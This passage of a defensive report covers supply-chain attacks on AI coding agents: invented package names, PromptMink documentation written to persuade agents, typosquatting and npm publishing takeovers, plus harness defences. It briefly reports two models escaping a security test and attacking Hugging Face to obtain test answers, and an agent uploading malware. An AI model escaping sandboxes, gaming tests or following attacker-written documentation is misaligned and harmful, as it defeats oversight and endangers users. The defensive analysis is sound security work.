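The rates are only roughly comparable because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements in the code rather than asking the models for a list. An import statement names a module, whose name can differ from the package's. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented packages. Fixing this and several smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

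All five models in Churilov's study, which came from four companies, generated the same 104 names for packages that don't exist. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of all five models. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from the same tutorials and documentation, which often refer to packages informally. If so, one company retraining its model wouldn't fix the problem for users of the others.

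These studies tested models that wrote code, and Churilov excluded agents that can look things up. An agent can search the registry first, and it gets an error if a package name doesn't exist. TrendAI, a security company, says live checks in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

A package name that a model invents may already exist. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. An agent that checked only whether a package exists would install one of these.

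Neither Churilov nor Spracklen and colleagues measured whether an agent checks a package's provenance without being told to. The 2025 study asked four models whether particular names were valid packages, and three of them were right more than 75% of the time. But this tests recall of package names, and correct recall doesn't establish who published the current version. Bagmar and Saraf found that none of four harnesses automatically checked a package's name, source or version, which is more relevant but concerns the harness rather than the model's behavior. It seems safest to design a harness on the assumption that the agent won't check provenance.

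### Invented names that somebody registered

Most of the well-known cases come from researchers who registered a name before an attacker could. One of them, Lanyado, published a harmless package as huggingface-cli, a name that models had invented. Aikido reports that the package got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and that Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

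In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift on npm. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to an article on longform.social, the name appeared in skills for agents and spread to 237 repositories as other developers copied and modified those skills. Downloads began as soon as Eriksen registered the package. The agents were following written instructions, so even an agent whose own model never invents names could have installed it.

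Churilov found that of 2,282 package names that didn't exist when models suggested them, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of those packages had contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register such names to protect people.

If 5% of a model's suggestions are invented and strangers register 1.1% of those, the share of suggestions that lead to a newly registered package is

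0.05 × 0.011 = 0.00055

or about one in 1,800. This assumes that strangers register names at random. A sensible attacker would choose the names that models repeat most often, which would raise the figure.

Churilov accidentally tested whether publishing a list of invented package names attracts attackers. The names that all five models invented were public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. Strangers registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. However, the study was too small to detect anything but a large increase in registrations.

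At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* gives the example of unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name resembles that of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. npm had blocked the package, but it still received 233 downloads a week in February 2026.

### PromptMink and documentation written for models

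Attackers can also try to make a model choose a package that exists. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that ReversingLabs named PromptMink, in which an AI coding agent added a malicious npm package, @validate-sdk/v2, to a cryptocurrency trading project.

The project was itself an autonomous trading agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the change, dated 28 February, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The package gave attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets. It was first uploaded in October 2025 and showed signs of having been written with AI. ReversingLabs links the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group.

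Mario Vuksan of ReversingLabs writes in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that the attackers designed their documentation more to convince an AI coding assistant than to convince a human developer. According to DZone, they did this in package descriptions, introductory files and embedded documentation.

The co-author line is good evidence that the model took part in the change. It doesn't show that the documentation persuaded the model, since a person could have asked for the package, or the model could have found it useful for another reason. PromptMink is therefore stronger evidence that attackers now write documentation for coding agents than that this reliably works.

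A provenance check would probably not have helped, because the attackers published @validate-sdk/v2 themselves. The package had been on npm for about four months, so a rule against brand-new packages would not have blocked it. Another package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, listed it as a dependency, so an agent could have received it without choosing it.

### Dependency confusion and typosquatting

In dependency confusion, an agent requests the right package name, but the installer fetches the package from the wrong registry. Suppose the company behind pdf-heron, the invented PDF converter, has a private package called heron-ledger, and an attacker publishes a package with the same name on PyPI. If an agent's new container lacks the setting that points to the company's own registry, the installer may fetch the attacker's version. The security researcher Alex Birsan showed in 2021 that installers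 could make this substitution without warning.

The company's expectations for heron-ledger can stop this, because the attacker can't produce an attestation from the company's own repository. SLSA recommends building internal packages at Build L2 or higher and checking them at every installation. The harness should store the expectations outside the container, because a mistake that removes the registry setting could remove them too.

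In typosquatting, the agent requests a wrong name, such as pdf-herron with a double r, for which the harness has no expectations. The harness can accept the publisher's own statement about the source, which will match the attestation, or it can refuse every name it doesn't know. Refusing works, but the protection then comes from the list of known names, not the attestation. According to SLSA, a requirement to publish source code mildly deters typosquatting and helps investigators.

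In late June 2026, at least seven npm packages appeared with names imitating those of Anthropic, OpenAI, LangChain, Ollama and others. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* reports about 20,000 downloads. The installation scripts collected data about users' cloud and login identities, and OpenSourceMalware traced the packages to a security startup. According to Vuksan, an agent running one of Anthropic's Claude models also uploaded malicious packages to PyPI during a security test in 2026.

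A harness could warn about names that closely resemble existing ones. Of the 104 names that every model in Churilov's study invented, 54 were one typed character away from a registered package's name, and 81 were within two. But npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so many legitimate packages also have names that close to another package's, and the warning would do little to distinguish invented names from real ones.

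### When a trusted repository name changes hands

Even the correct package can come from the wrong publisher if the registry identifies publishers by names that others can take over. In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed such a flaw in npm's trusted publishing.

For each package, npm recorded the name (owner/repository) of the GitHub repository allowed to release it. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token that the workflow sends to npm. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm did not check this number. If the maintainer renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and gain permission to publish the package.

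The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored the number only until the repository's first successful release. The flaw therefore affected maintainers who had set up trusted publishing for a repository but never released anything from it.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined downloads a month. GitHub permanently retires the names of some popular repositories, but Bloom says it counted only names that a stranger could claim. The researchers tested the attack on their own package. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used it in a real attack.

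A release published this way carries a valid attestation. Suppose pdf-heron is also on npm, and its publisher moves the repository from heron/pdf-heron to heron-tools/pdf-heron. The genuine repository keeps its number, here 5501. A stranger then creates a new heron/pdf-heron, which gets the number 9902, and releases a malicious version from it:

| Source that the harness expects | Result for the stranger's release |
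|---|---|
| heron/pdf-heron, the old name | Accepts |
| heron-tools/pdf-heron, the new name | Refuses |
| Repository number 5501 | Refuses |

The last check requires an attestation that records the number. pnpm's "no-downgrade" policy might not help, because the stranger's version could be the package's first with an attestation, which would make it look better supported than the genuine earlier releases. Reused account names on Hugging Face cause the same problem for models.

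Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish a release, and the first release ties it to the repository's permanent ID number. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether this also applies to configurations that had published before the change. The fix doesn't correct a harness's own list of expected repositories, so any harness that stores only names should add the ID numbers or at least check for repositories that have moved.

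### Fixing the choice in advance

A person can't realistically review every package an agent picks. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, though that package may not have been compromised.

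Alternatively, a company can make most of the choices before the task begins by keeping an allowlist of packages its agents may install. For PDF conversion, the entry could name pdf-heron, its registry, its repository number, and the digest of an approved version. If the agent requests pdf-herron or an invented name, the harness blocks the installation. The list must also cover dependencies, since the agent never sees most of their names.

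An allowlist moves the choice of packages to whoever maintains the list. If that person asks a coding assistant to suggest packages, documentation like PromptMink's could get the attackers' package onto the list, and every agent that uses the list would then install it.

A company can enforce the list of approved packages by running an internal mirror, a registry that holds copies of those packages, and blocking the agent's container from reaching any other registry. A request for an unapproved name then produces an error, and a public package can't replace a private one. This works only if the mirror doesn't automatically fetch missing packages from the public registry. SLSA's draft Dependency track would require a similar single route for packages that enter a build.

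The mirror also needs protection, because agents must be able to contact it, which makes it one of the few systems they can attack directly. Vuksan recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a security test through a previously unknown flaw in the package proxy that supplied their tools. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers.

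The agent also must not be able to edit the rules. NVIDIA's OpenShell, part of a safety platform launched in September 2026, runs each agent in a sandbox and applies policy outside the agent's own process. Vuksan supports this design but warns that a policy engine can establish only whether an agent may install a package, not whether the package is what it is claimed to be. Vuksan has a commercial interest in this argument, since ReversingLabs supplies file inspection for the platform. The argument is still correct, because a rule that allowed postmark-mcp by name would have allowed the version that copied users' emails.

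Some tasks will need a package that isn't on the list, so the harness will have to ask a person. It should show that person the registry's record of the package, including its age, publisher and source repository. The agent's summary is a poor basis for approval because the agent may have taken it from documentation that an attacker wrote to persuade it.
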